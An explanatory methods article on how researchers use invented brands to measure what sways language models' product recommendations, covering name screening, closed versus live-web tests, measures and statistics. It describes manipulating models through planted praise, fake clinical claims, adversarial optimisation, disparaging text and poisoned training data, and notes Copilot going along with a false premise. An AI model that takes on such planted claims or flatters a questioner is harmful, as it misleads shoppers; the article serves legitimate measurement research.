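# Invented brands in experiments on what influences language models

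## What an invented brand is and why researchers use one

An invented brand is a brand, product or company that researchers make up for an experiment. Researchers often use them to study what influences which products language models recommend. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they learn to write from huge amounts of text. In a typical experiment, Chu and Hou (2026, *Incumbent Advantage*) asked a model to recommend one of ten skincare products with the same active ingredient, strength, volume, price, rating (4.5 out of 5) and number of reviews (5,000). One product had a real name, such as CeraVe or Paula's Choice, and the other nine were invented. A model with no preference among names would choose the real product about one time in ten. Across 670 trials in English and Chinese, the three commercial models tested chose the real product every time.

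The made-up names make this result easier to interpret. Chu and Hou screened them with web searches and with the models themselves, and discarded any that a model seemed to know something about. If all ten products had been real, CeraVe could have won because of its formula, its fame, its reviews or the known faults of a rival. Each product also had its own short neutral description, but with a score of 670 to 0, that difference probably mattered little. The preference was easy to overturn, however. In a follow-up, an invented product needed a rating only about 0.075 stars higher to win half the time.

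### Basic concepts

A language model can draw on learned knowledge, which it acquired in training, and on text supplied with the question. In many products, a separate step called retrieval fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. AI search is a consumer service that retrieves web pages and writes an answer citing them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The service rewrites the question as search queries, fetches candidate pages, scores them for relevance and credibility, and passes selected passages to a model, which writes the reply with links.

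Language models still draw on learned knowledge when they search the web. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, followed three services' answers to commercial questions for 90 days and found that ChatGPT adds brands it has already learned about to its search queries. For 46% of its brand mentions, they found no supporting page. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put Italian consumer questions to three services with web search switched on and off. A brand that people look up on Google ten times as often as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it, so searching did not reduce the advantage of being well known.

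Companies want to be in these answers. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of writing or placing content so that AI systems mention or recommend something more often, and Liu and colleagues counted 13 firms that sell it. It is hard to tell from observation alone whether the advice works. Chen and Koudas found that pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one. But when they compared pages of the same website, those with a block received 3% fewer citations, a statistically insignificant difference. The 18% gap had appeared because such blocks are most common on sites that the services cite a lot anyway. Researchers therefore run experiments to measure influence, which here means a change in what a model mentions, cites, ranks or recommends that is caused by something the experimenter altered.

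Those four verbs mean different things. An answer mentions a brand when the name appears in its text. It cites a page when it links to that page as a source, and Monaco and colleagues count a brand as cited only when the link leads to its official site. In 36% of the mentions they checked, the name appeared only on third-party pages, so an answer can mention a brand without linking to its site. Ranking puts brands in an order, and recommending presents one as something to choose. The brand that models mention most can differ from the one they recommend. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) questioned 102 models about 42 product categories. The models mostly answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but mostly settled on Brooks when asked to recommend some and then pick one. The favourite changed between these questions in 26 of the 42 categories. Experimenters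 therefore need both a mention rate, the share of answers that name the brand, and a recommendation rate, the share that present it as something to choose.

### Removing what the model already knows

Parikh's figures show why real brands are difficult to use in experiments. If a team adds a glowing review of Brooks to a page and the model recommends Brooks, it might well have done so without the review. The team can determine whether the review had an effect, and in which direction, by asking the question with and without it. The size of the effect is harder to establish with a real brand. In Chu and Hou's first test, where all ten products had the same specifications, CeraVe won every trial in which it appeared, so no review could have raised its win rate. The same review might have a large effect on a brand absent from the model's training data.

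Advertising researchers faced this problem with human subjects. Geuens and De Pelsmacker (2017), in *Planning and conducting experimental advertising research and questionnaire design*, repeat advice already in print by 2005 to invent a brand when the brand is not part of the research question. People who know a brand bring memories, beliefs and feelings to the test, so a measure of brand recall reflects years of past exposure as well as the new advert. They write that if every version of the advert uses the same real brand, the differences between versions should remain, but the effect sizes may be wrong. Studies of brands themselves, such as how a familiar name carries over to a new kind of product, still need real brands.

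One of their worries mostly disappears with a language model. A person who rates a brand before seeing an advert may adjust the second rating to fit the first. A model queried in a fresh session has no record of the earlier question, so researchers can easily measure its opinion of a real brand beforehand. This somewhat weakens the case for inventing one. But measuring beforehand doesn't remove ceiling effects or show whether the model used the new text or relied on memory. Outside marketing, *MemoReason* (2026) uses invented names to address this last problem. Its benchmark replaces the real people, places and organisations in documents with non-existent ones, so the model can't answer from memory.

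Invented brands make an experiment less realistic. Geuens and De Pelsmacker want test adverts to look like real adverts. Karpinska Krakowiak (2018), in *Wykorzystanie Marek Rzeczywistych i Fikcyjnych w Eksperymentach*, found that real brands drew more positive responses than invented ones in a series of experiments on humorous advertising.

The other precedent for these experiments is the hiring audit, in which researchers change only the name on a CV and compare how employers respond. Monaco and colleagues cite audits in which names associated with White people fared better, and they applied the same design to product pages. They took a real page, replaced every brand and product name with a placeholder, and filled the placeholders with real or invented names. Four models then ranked the page among five pages for 24 shopping questions. Its average position was 3.21 with its real name and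 3.65 with an invented one.

They also tested the same page, for the same invented product, once under a little-known real brand unrelated to the product and once under an invented brand. The real brand came out 0.19 positions ahead. An invented name evidently puts a product at a disadvantage, because it marks the product as a newcomer. Comparisons remain fair when every product in the test is invented, as in the catalogue of ten coffee machines that Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) used in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, since all of them share that disadvantage. It does affect the result when an invented brand is compared with a real one.

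### Keeping real companies out of it

The second reason for inventing a brand is to avoid winning or losing customers for a real company. In many of these experiments, researchers plant unearned praise. Chu and Hou, for example, cited clinical trials that never took place for some of their products, to see how much influence such claims would have. Text like that could be false advertising if it were about a real company. Planted text can also disparage a competitor, as Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*.

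Researchers often give both reasons together. Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, invented 60 brands and inserted them into copies of ordinary web articles to avoid manipulating real companies and to limit what the models might already know. They achieved both aims because the articles stayed in a private collection, but a design can easily achieve one without the other.

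Liu and colleagues controlled well for prior knowledge. They first checked that ten AI search services had no substantial information about an invented concept or an invented product, then published articles about both on public platforms. Within seven days, eight of the ten services cited the material on the invented concept. The team deleted all the articles after taking measurements on day eleven, but Doubao, the assistant from the Chinese company ByteDance, kept citing the missing pages until the test ended on day fifteen. No company was harmed, but anyone who asked about the concept or product during the test could have received made-up facts with a source attached.

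Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used real companies instead of invented ones to study whether planted text can tilt a model's preference between two companies. One pair was Boeing and Airbus. The ordinary web text in the training mix presumably included plenty about both companies in each pair, so the planted text was not the models' only source of information about them. The team protected the companies and everyone else by training its own research models and simulating the planting on stored copies of web pages.

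Using an invented brand keeps a model's prior knowledge from affecting the results and protects the interests of real companies, but only containing the experiment protects the public. Nestaas and colleagues did both on the open web. They put invented cameras on pages of their own site and told Bing's AI search to look for products on that site, which kept the pages out of other people's searches. They concede that real users are unlikely to phrase a request that way.

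### Three routes to the model

How much containment an experiment needs depends on whether the altered text reaches the model with the question, through the live web, or in the training data.

| Route | What a test can show | Whom it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied text (the prompt or a private document collection) | Whether the answer changes once the model has the text; with a private collection, also whether retrieval finds it | Nobody outside the experiment, as long as the text stays private |
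| Live web | Whether a deployed service finds, cites and repeats a published text, and how soon | Anyone who reads the page or asks a related question, sometimes even after deletion |
| Training data | Whether learned knowledge itself changes, so that the effect appears with no added text in the prompt | Nobody, if researchers train a model and keep it to themselves; the users of later models, if they plant the text on the web |

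An experiment of the first kind is a closed test, in which the altered text reaches only the model under test. Closed tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but their results can be badly misleading about what would happen with retrieval. In Chu and Hou's experiment, the real brand won every time against identical products when there was no retrieval step. They then added a simple one that passed only five of the ten products to the model. The brand was never among the five, because its description resembled the query less than most of the others did, and its recommendation rate fell to zero. When the step passed on all ten, the brand won every time again.

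A live-web test publishes altered text on the public internet and then queries deployed systems, so it covers every step from publication to answer. Because it is hard to know where an answer came from, experimenters plant a marker, a distinctive phrase, name or number that they can trace to their own text if it appears in an answer. Markers also show that a service can cite a page without using what it says. After a service first cited one of Liu and colleagues' articles about the invented product, 36% of later answers on the subject, pooled across services, cited one of the articles, and under 5% contained a marker.

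*Taken out of context* (2023) is the clearest small example of the training-data route, though it doesn't involve shopping. The researchers further trained a model on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including "Pangolin", which replies to everything in German. They then tested whether the model could behave like these chatbots without any instructions in the prompt. Larger models did better. An invented name is especially useful here because a model can only have learned about the Pangolin chatbot from documents the experimenters wrote.

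The routes are less separate in practice than in the table. Developers gather much of their training text from the web, and Graf and colleagues estimate that a small share of the comments outsiders leave on web pages would remain after crawling and filtering. A team that puts an invented brand online for a one-week live-web test may therefore unintentionally add a few lines to a later model's training data.

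## Inventing the name and checking that it is unknown

A name that looks new may belong to a small company, or to a defunct brand whose reviews remain in models' training data. Researchers therefore invent more names than they need. They search for each one on the web and in domain and trademark records, prompt every model in the test for information about it, and discard the names that fail these checks. They then randomly assign the remaining names to roles in the experiment. Published experiments usually describe only some of these steps. A name that passes every check can still distort the result, because it may not be neutral.

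### Generating candidates

The quickest way to invent names is to ask a language model. Chu and Hou had GPT-4o-mini write 30 names for each of four kinds of skincare product, then screened them and kept nine of each, 36 in all. They don't report how many names failed at each step. Their ten-product comparisons needed nine names, so some of the other 84 may have been usable.

The names closely resemble those that skincare companies already use. Four of the 36 contain "Derma" or "Dermal", four contain "Pure" and six contain "Skin". The moisturisers include a BioRadiant cream, and the cleansers include a BioRadiant wash. GPT-4o-mini wrote the names and was also one of the three models that later chose among the products. This made no difference in the first test, because no invented product won a trial, but a model choosing between invented brands might favour names it wrote. To avoid this,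 a separate model or a person can write the names.

Monaco and colleagues preferred coined words with no obvious meaning, such as Dalveris for bicycle insurance, Zorvane for padel rackets and Kervino for running shoes. They did not allow an invented name to share any distinctive word, root, translation or form with the real ones. Liu and colleagues used both coined and descriptive names. They gave parts of an imaginary exoskeleton names like Nirexal-7 and Qadrelq-5, but called one of their invented shops Temporary Bookstore. Coined words are easier to check, because almost any search result for Qadrelq-5 will be about the experiment, while many real shops could match Temporary Bookstore.

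### Searching the web, domains and trademarks

Chu and Hou removed every candidate with more than 100 Google results. This limit is loose, because a name with 60 results passes even though they could be a small firm's website and its reviews. An ordinary phrase can also have thousands of results without being anyone's brand, so reading the first page of results is more informative than counting them.

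In *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) was stricter, inventing a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei, a name that had no Google results. Makosiewicz works for Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for tracking visibility in search engines and AI answers.

Monaco and colleagues also required that nobody had registered a web domain for the name. A domain check can reveal a company that appears too low in search results for anyone to notice. Their list of names specifies .it, the Italian national ending, and a check limited to .it would miss a firm that uses only a .com address.

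Neither Chu and Hou nor Liu and colleagues describe a trademark search, which is fairly easy with free databases such as the World Intellectual Property Organization's Global Brand Database. The search should cover similar spellings and sounds as well as exact matches, at least for the type of goods in the test. It will still miss unregistered brands. If it covers only live trademarks, it will also miss discontinued brands, whose old adverts and reviews may still be in a model's training data.

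The 18 names that Chu and Hou used in a follow-up with USB cables and AA batteries most need a web search, since they mention only the check on the models. Two of the battery names, EnerCell and PowerCore Plus, are built from common words in the battery trade. EnerCell also ends like Duracell, the real battery in that test, and DuraPlug, one of the invented cables, begins like it. None of this shows that a real company owns either battery name, but anyone who wants to reuse the list should look them up first. If a company does own one, the models might already know the brand, and any false claims in the experiment would be about a real company.

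### Asking the models

Chu and Hou asked all three models about each candidate name and removed any name that prompted specific product information. They also tested whether the models would name the real brands, by asking each model 5 to 30 times for its top five brands in the category. Every real brand they used appeared in every English list, but in Chinese the sunscreen brand EltaMD appeared in at most 20% of any model's lists. The information a model produces about a brand evidently depends on the language of the question, so an invented name needs screening in every language of the experiment.

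The screening question should be neutral, such as "What do you know about this brand?" Makosiewicz used xAI's Grok model to generate 56 questions about Xarumei, many with false premises, and put them to eight AI products. When asked why everyone on X was praising Xarumei's paperweights, Microsoft's Copilot replied that they had become a cult favourite. That reply shows that the model will go along with a questioner, but it doesn't indicate that the model had encountered the name before.

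Liu and colleagues turned this check into a number, which they call prior knowledge density. Before publishing anything, they ask N AI search services about a topic *t*. A service scores 1 if its response is substantive, meaning that it contains at least one factual claim specific to the topic, and 0 otherwise. The density is the average score:

PKD(*t*) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N

Two of the researchers label the responses independently and discuss any disagreements. If they still can't agree, they count the response as substantive. A topic passes if its density is below 0.05.

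One of their inventions was the Polar Coordinate Split Ergonomic Mechanical Keyboard. If nine of ten services have no information about it and the tenth describes a stand that tilts by 17 degrees, the density is 1/10, or 0.1, and the keyboard fails. If the tenth service has no information either, the density is 0 and the keyboard passes. With ten services the density can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so "below 0.05" means that no service gave a substantive answer.

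For a later test, in which they paid a marketing firm to place articles about an invented research method, the team reported a density below 0.01 across ten AI search services and three ordinary search engines. One hit among 13 would give 0.077, so this threshold, like the 0.05 one, allows no hits. The 0.05 threshold allows a hit only when there are at least 21 services. The average is then a poor guide, because a name could pass even if one service already had plenty of information about it, which would make that service's results unusable. It is simpler to report the result for each service and drop any name that one of them recognises.

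Zero hits is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models' answers vary between runs. If a service says something substantive about a name in one out of five attempts, a single question will miss this 80% of the time, and ten questions in fresh sessions will all miss it about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). The definition of the density doesn't specify how many times to ask.

A substantive answer can also be false. A model that makes up a founder and a headquarters for an unknown company has made factual claims, so it counts as having prior knowledge under this definition. Discarding the name is still sensible, because later results will be harder to interpret if the model already makes things up about the brand. But to judge whether the name appeared in the model's training data, researchers need a comparison, such as how often the model invents facts when asked the same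 question about a few random strings of letters.

For topics that people already discuss online, Liu and colleagues apply the same formula to their markers. A service scores 1 if its answer before publication contains any of the markers, so the check only works if the markers are distinctive. For the topic of whether AI will replace junior programmers, the markers they list include a made-up research firm, a made-up percentage and the phrase "junior developers". Many answers to that question would contain that phrase anyway, so the topic would fail if the formula were applied literally, but the team reports that every set of markers passed.

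Later models may also learn invented names from the papers that used them. Chu and Hou published their full list, as did Monaco and colleagues. A team that reuses one of these names has to screen it again on current models.

### Names that systems change into other names

Xarumei had no Google results, but according to Makosiewicz, Perplexity still failed about 40% of the 56 questions because it confused the name with that of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi and kept describing the brand as a smartphone maker. A check for near-identical spellings would probably not have caught this, since the two names are four single-letter changes apart.

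A critique in Search Engine Journal suggests, more charitably, that Perplexity had correctly understood that Xarumei was not a real brand. Whether or not it is right, the experimenter gets answers about smartphones and can learn very little from them about how the system treats an unknown maker of paperweights.

The same problem can look like a negative result. When Liu and colleagues published posts about ten invented everyday products and businesses, such as a toy and a soymilk shop, nine left some trace in the answers of AI search services. The tenth, the Muxi Yige aroma storage box, left none in 210 answers. The team read through the answers and found that the services had apparently misread the name or rewritten it into something else, and so never selected the posts. Without this check, the team might have concluded that the services were good at ignoring planted posts about storage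 boxes.

A system can have no information about a name and still replace it with a similar one, and asking whether it knows the name will not always reveal this. Researchers should also ask each service an ordinary shopping question that contains the name, and check that the name appears unchanged in the answer. Some services show the search queries they used, which makes the check easier.

### What an unknown name suggests

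People and models can both infer qualities from a name they have never seen. Peec AI's *brand name bias in ai descriptions* (2026) is the most direct test of this on language models, though it comes from a vendor with an interest in the subject. The company made 80 pairs of invented names, one positive and one negative in each pair, and asked four models to describe the brands with web search off. On nearly every model, the positive name got the better description. In rare cases the model described the dictionary word instead of the company, as when an invented payroll firm called Unethical Inc. was described as "Dishonest, Corrupt, Deceptive".

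Real brands with odd names, such as Slack and Riot, didn't suffer from this. The effect appeared only where the models lacked information about the company. This is a problem for experimenters, because screening selects names that models know nothing about, and those are the names whose wording matters most.

In Chu and Hou's list, "Derma" suggests medical expertise and "Labs" suggests research. These hints can't explain why CeraVe beat all the invented products, but they could matter when a team compares two invented brands, particularly if one also gets a claim about dermatologists. In a test of clinical language that compared SkinCrafters Pro with NatureNest Elixir, one name would have an advantage before any clinical language was added.

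Coined words avoid most of this, but not all. Fiorvale, one of Monaco and colleagues' perfume names, contains the Italian for "flower", and Brezzaria, a Sicilian tour operator, sounds like the Italian for "breeze". The sound alone can also carry meaning, which linguists call sound symbolism. For example, people match "bouba" to a round shape and "kiki" to a spiky one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) repeated the test with 20 made-up words. ChatGPT chose the round shape for 79% of the round-sounding words and 49% of the spiky-sounding ones, and Vicuna, a smaller open model, did so for 38% and 32%. Both models are old and may have been trained on the human study that supplied the words, and the test was about shapes, not purchases. It's unclear whether the sound of a name changes what a current model recommends.

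Names written by a model also call for care. *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models can make up words whose meanings people and other models can guess. A name that one model coins for a face cream may therefore suggest face cream to another model that reads it.

In *Phonetic Symbolism and Brand Name Preference*, Lowrey and Shrum (2007) asked people to choose between invented brand names that differed only in a vowel sound. Such pairs would suit an experiment on how names affect models. They suit other experiments less well, because a model, or the script that counts brand names in its answers, could easily confuse two names that differ by one letter.

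### Assigning names to roles

No name is perfectly neutral, so researchers have to keep the differences between names from coinciding with the differences they want to measure. Suppose name A adds *a* percentage points to a brand's recommendation rate, name B adds *b*, and the text under test adds *t*. If A always carries the text and B never does, the measured difference is *t* + *a* − *b*, and researchers can't separate the three. If A and B each carry the text in half of the trials, *a* and *b* cancel in the average and leave *t*. This assumes that the text helps both names equally, which researchers can check by comparing the results for each name.

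With more than two names, a random draw for each trial serves the same purpose. When Chu and Hou added a retrieval step, they randomly picked which invented brand would get the persuasive text for each trial.

Liu and colleagues tested whether more articles about a product lead to more citations, using a different invented product for each of six article quantities. Nirexal-7, a backpack, got one article, and Riivont-9, a brain chip, got 20. Citations rose with the number of articles, but the team describes this only as an association, because the product changed along with the quantity. Using several names per quantity would have helped, and would also have protected the result against a single bad name like that of the aroma box.

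### The rest of the profile

A brand also needs a product, a description and usually some kind of address. Chu and Hou matched the products' specifications, which still leaves differences between the descriptions. Monaco and colleagues avoided these differences by changing only the names on a page, including the product's technology names, codes and web address.

Models can still recognise the real page behind an adapted one. Monaco and colleagues removed all the names from their 24 pages and asked the models which real brand each page belonged to. The models answered correctly 38% of the time. All 12 answers were correct for a serum by The Ordinary, and none were for three of the insurance pages. Because the models were asked to guess, they probably recognise fewer pages when they are only ranking them. The team found no link between recognition and the advantage of the true brand. Writing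 the profile from scratch avoids the problem but makes the profile somewhat less realistic.

Contact details need the most care. The articles that Makosiewicz planted about Xarumei included endorsements from two real celebrities and named the supposed founders Robert Martinez and Jennifer Lawson, names shared by many real people. One article put the workshop in Nova City, California, which does not exist. An impossible address ensures that no resident is bothered, but it may also help a model identify the brand as fake. When asked about the workshop, GPT-5 pointed out that there is no such city.

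Selvam and Ghosh (2026) dealt with these problems on a larger scale in *ProfileFoundry*, when they generated 100,000 imaginary adults for research on privacy and memory. The adults' email addresses all end in profilefoundry.example. An internet standard from 1999, RFC 2606, reserves the ending .example, so nobody can register such a domain and receive the mail. A stranger could, however, register the unregistered .it domains of Monaco and colleagues at any time. A .example address is enough for a closed test, but a live-web test needs a working website, so the researchers have to register a domain and keep control of it afterwards.

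Personal names are harder to make safe. Selvam and Ghosh compared their profiles with about 684,000 notable people in Wikidata and flagged 342 that shared a name and either a birth year or a birthplace with one of them. They didn't screen for resemblance to ordinary people, because no suitable register exists and building one would create privacy risks. They also warn users never to contact anyone using the generated phone numbers and addresses. Most brand profiles can do without a named founder or a phone number. If a profile needs a number, it can use one from 555-0100 to 555-0199, the range North America sets aside for fictional use.

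The names of invented organisations that vouch for the product need the same searches as the brand name, since a real laboratory could otherwise appear to endorse a product that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues avoided impersonating real people and chose institutions that clearly don't exist, such as the Stellar Orbit Fluid Dynamics Institute.

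## Building the comparison and measuring the answer

After screening the names, researchers need two sets of answers, one from a model that received the text under test and one from a model that received the same material without it. If nothing else differs, the difference between the two sets estimates the text's influence. Researchers spend most of their effort keeping everything else the same, then deciding what to count and estimating how far the count could be off by chance.

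### Changing one element at a time

Kriplani and Wang kept the two versions of their articles unusually close. In each of 1,000 articles, they replaced one sentence with a version that named an invented brand once, and used a script to confirm that the rest of the text was identical. They assigned brands to articles before writing any insertions, so no method could use whichever brand fitted most easily. They also did not show the altered sentences to the model that wrote the test questions, because questions based on the altered text would have suited that text too well.

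Adding one sentence to a product description can change several things at once. Suppose a team wants to know whether mentioning a laboratory test makes models recommend a cable more often. If it adds "This cable passed a laboratory test" to one description and nothing to the other, the first description is also longer and repeats the word "cable". A better control is to give the other description a sentence of similar length that makes no claim about quality, such as "This cable ships in a cardboard box".

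The untreated baseline has to use the same question format as the treatment. When Chu and Hou offered ten products with equal specifications, no invented product won. When they offered two, the invented one won between 3.6% and 6.0% of the time. A team that measured its baseline with ten products and its treatment with two would mistake that difference for an effect of the text.

A product's place in the list also matters. In Chu and Hou's ranking trials, list position accounted for 6.5% of the variation in rank and brand name for only 1.2%. Each brand should therefore appear in every position equally often. Shuffling the list for every call makes the positions nearly equal over hundreds of calls, and it also varies which brands appear next to each other. With ten brands, the simplest method is to write ten lists, each time moving every brand down one place and the last one to the top, but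 most brands then keep the same neighbours. An unknown brand that comes straight after a famous one would do so in nine lists out of ten.

Names need the same rotation, but small experiments can't always balance every factor. To compare publishing platforms, Liu and colleagues wrote five pairs of articles about obscure places and varied which of two opposing stances each platform received. With five pairs, the most even split possible is three to two, and the team acknowledges that it did not fully cross topic, stance and platform.

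### Crossing two elements

A single comparison shows the effect of one element under one set of conditions. To find out whether that effect depends on a second element, researchers vary both and test every combination. Chu and Hou did this with pairs of products, one with a known name and one with an invented name, and gave each product either a better or a worse specification. The table shows how often the models chose the known name.

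| | Invented name, better specification | Invented name, worse specification |
|---|---|---|
| **Known name, better specification** | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| **Known name, worse specification** | 3.0% | 96.7% |

When the invented product had the worse specification, the known product's specification made almost no difference (95.8% against 96.7%). When the invented product had the better specification, giving the known product a worse specification lowered its result by 93.6 percentage points. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects, 94.5 points, an interaction. Testing only equal products would have suggested that only the name matters, while testing only cases where the invented product was better would have suggested that the name hardly matters.

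Researchers also have to choose the levels carefully. In another of Chu and Hou's tests, the models ranked ten products. With high specifications, known and invented names both had an average rank of 1.00, and with low specifications they averaged 9.61 and 9.98. A two-by-two test with only those levels would have found almost no effect of the name. With medium specifications, however, known names averaged 1.50 and invented names 5.62. The levels also affect the shares of variation. Specifications accounted for 82.4% of the variation in rank partly because the test included very good and very bad ones. Brand would probably have had a larger share in a catalogue of middling products.

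### Choosing what to count

Six measures cover most experiments. Researchers calculate each one separately for the treated and untreated versions, then take the difference.

| Measure | Formula | Use it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Mention rate | answers that name the brand ÷ all answers | whether users would see the name at all |
| Recommendation rate | answers that present the brand as something to choose ÷ all answers | whether the model would steer users towards it |
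| Change in rank | average rank without the altered text − average rank with it | how many places the brand moved up |
| Cite rate | answers that link to at least one altered page ÷ all answers | whether the service used the page as a visible source |
| Marker appearance rate | answers that contain at least one marker ÷ all answers | whether the page's content reached the answer |
| Mention rate given retrieval | answers that name the brand after retrieval of the altered passage ÷ answers for which the system retrieved that passage | whether the model used the passage once it had it |

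A language model can mention a brand more often without recommending it more often. Kriplani and Wang compared their insertion method with a simpler one that wrote five candidate sentences and kept the best. For broad questions and brands from a different field than the article, their method raised Qwen3-8B's mention rate from 16.9% to 21.1%, while the recommendation rate fell from 7.0% to 6.5%.

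Citations and markers can diverge even further. In the seven-day test by Liu and colleagues, once Perplexity first cited an article about the invented concept, it cited such an article in 37% of its answers on the subject, and none of those 35 answers contained a marker. For Doubao, the citation rate was 86% and the marker rate was 66%. Conversely, two answers contained a marker although the service had not yet cited any of the articles on that topic.

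The choice of denominator matters as much as the choice of measure. Across all topics in that test, 176 answers cited one of the team's articles. That is 17.5% of all 1,004 answers, but 46.9% of the 375 answers that came after a service had first cited an article on the topic. The first figure includes the time a service takes to find a new page, while the second measures how often it cites the articles afterwards. The second also leaves out every service that never cited them, so it is little help in estimating the chance that a new page will be cited.

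A brand that the model leaves out has no rank. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking the model to rank every product, or they can score each brand by the reciprocal of its rank, so that first place scores 1, second place ½ and absence 0. Kriplani and Wang score retrieval this way, counting only the first ten passages.

Where retrieval is involved, splitting the mention rate in two shows where a text fails. If the brand can reach the answer only through the altered passage, then:

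mention rate = retrieval rate × mention rate given retrieval

In Kriplani and Wang's best case, the system retrieved the altered passage for 82.2% of questions, and GPT-5-mini named the brand in 75.9% of those cases. Multiplying these rates gives 62.4%, close to the 62.7% they measured. For broad questions, the calculated rate is 32.1% and the measured rate is 35.3%, so the rates may have had slightly different denominators, or the brand may have reached some answers another way. Recommendation rates can be split in the same way. When Chu and Hou's retrieval step forwarded five of ten products to the models and one invented rival had a persuasive text, the real brand was among the five in only 11 of 180 trials, and the models recommended it in all 11. Its recommendation rate was only 6.1% because it rarely reached the models, which preferred it as strongly as before.

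When the real brand was never among the five, the rate given retrieval was 0 divided by 0. Researchers should report it as undefined, since a zero would suggest that the model had the brand's description and rejected it. The rate given retrieval also isn't a fair way to compare two texts if the system retrieves one more often than the other. The system will retrieve that text for harder questions too, where the brand is less relevant, and the text's rate may fall for that reason alone. Researchers can compare the texts fairly at this stage by giving both directly to the model.

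### Grading the answers

A script can count mentions by searching for the brand's name. This takes little computing and gives the same result every time, but it misses misspelt or translated names, and it counts "I can't find any information about Xarumei" as a mention. Liu and colleagues search for exact phrases and number patterns, and two researchers then read possible paraphrases. If the two can't agree, they record the marker as absent. In the earlier check for prior knowledge, they treat unresolved cases as knowledge, so both rules make it harder to find an effect.

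Choices are easier to grade if the model states them in a fixed form. Chu and Hou asked the models to end each answer with the letter of the chosen product. Grading open-ended recommendations takes judgement, and Kriplani and Wang used GPT-5-mini for this. It counted a brand as recommended if the answer presented the brand as something the user could choose, use, buy, consider or prefer. They concede that this grading may add noise. The definition is also rather broad, and GPT-5-mini was one of the five models under test, so it graded some of its own answers.

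Eight people who judged 50 of the study's paragraphs also disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement was 0.65 on whether a paragraph was promotional and 0.40 on whether it sounded natural.

Random grading errors shrink a measured effect. Suppose a judge correctly flags a fraction *s* of the true recommendations and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the other answers. If the true recommendation rate is *p*, the measured rate is *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so a true difference of *d* between two versions is measured as *d*(*s* − *f*). With *s* at 0.9 and *f* at 0.1, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 16. This assumes equal error rates for both versions. A judge that mistakes promotional wording for a recommendation would wrongly flag more answers to the promotional version, and could produce a difference where none exists.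 Hiding the version from the judge helps only if the wording of the answer doesn't reveal it.

NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an AI measurement network that includes nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking a model judge against human labels on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, which uses that sample to correct the full result. In its simplest form, researchers subtract the judge's rate in the sample from the human rate, then add the difference to the judge's rate over all answers. For example, if the judge finds recommendations in 40% of all answers, and in the sample people find them in 30% and the judge in 36%, the corrected rate is 40% + (30% − 36%) = 34%.

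Some answers can't be graded. Chu and Hou dropped these, which made little difference in their first skincare test, where they lost two. In the follow-up with cables and batteries, they lost 27 of 240 answers, mostly from Gemini in Chinese. Each model had 40 calls in each language, so that combination could have lost as much as two-thirds of its data. All 213 usable answers chose the real brand. If none of the 27 missing answers had chosen it, the rate would have been 88.8%, so the rate across all 240 calls is between 88.8% and 100%. This range requires no assumption about why the answers are missing.

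Researchers can repeat a call that timed out, but refusals belong in the denominator because a user who gets a refusal gets no recommendation. Altered text may also cause refusals, for instance if the model treats it as manipulation, and dropping those answers would hide part of the text's effect. NAAIMES advises reading transcripts as well as running automatic checks, because some refusals are subtle.

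### Why repeated calls are not independent

When a model answers the same question 100 times, the answers are correlated because they share a model, a question and a set of products. If one answer recommends CeraVe, the next probably will too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in fine-tuned models, explains that treating such answers as independent is a mistake that is easy to overlook, because it leaves the average unchanged and only narrows the interval around it.

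The standard correction is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, credits to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If each block contains *n* answers and the correlation between answers in the same block is ρ, then:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

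In a constructed example, a team runs 24 blocks of 100 calls, each block with a different combination of model, product type and language. The models recommend the brand in 73% of the 2,400 answers, and the within-block correlation is 0.2.

- Design effect: 1 + 0.2 × 99 = 20.8
- Effective observations: 2,400 ÷ 20.8 ≈ 115
- 95% margin: 1.96 × √(0.73 × 0.27 ÷ 115) ≈ 0.081, or about 8 percentage points

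If the team treated all 2,400 answers as independent, it would report a margin of 1.8 points.

More calls per block would barely reduce the margin, which would be 8.0 points even with 200 calls in each. Ten calls per block would give a margin of 9.4 points at a tenth of the original cost. Spreading the same 2,400 calls over 48 blocks would reduce the margin to 5.8 points. It is therefore better to spend money on more product types, languages and wordings than on repeating the same prompt.

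The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) measured correlations between 0.08 and 0.16 for AI agents' sessions in the same code repository, but they can be much higher in brand experiments. For one kind of persuasive text, Chu and Hou found that an invented product beat the real one in 73.3% of trials, over 24 blocks with about 20 calls each. Their 95% interval ran from 58.9% to 86.7%, which by the formula above implies a correlation of roughly 0.6. Results differed a lot between models, and Claude's varied so much between product types and languages that its rate of 55% had an interval from 24.4% to 85.0%.

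They calculated these intervals with a cluster bootstrap. A program draws 24 blocks at random from the original 24, with repeats allowed, keeps all the answers in each, and recalculates the rate. It does this 2,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used the same method for 15 tasks with five attempts each, and found that intervals that ignored the grouping were typically about 1.5 times narrower. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that standard errors were up to three times larger after accounting for groups of related questions.

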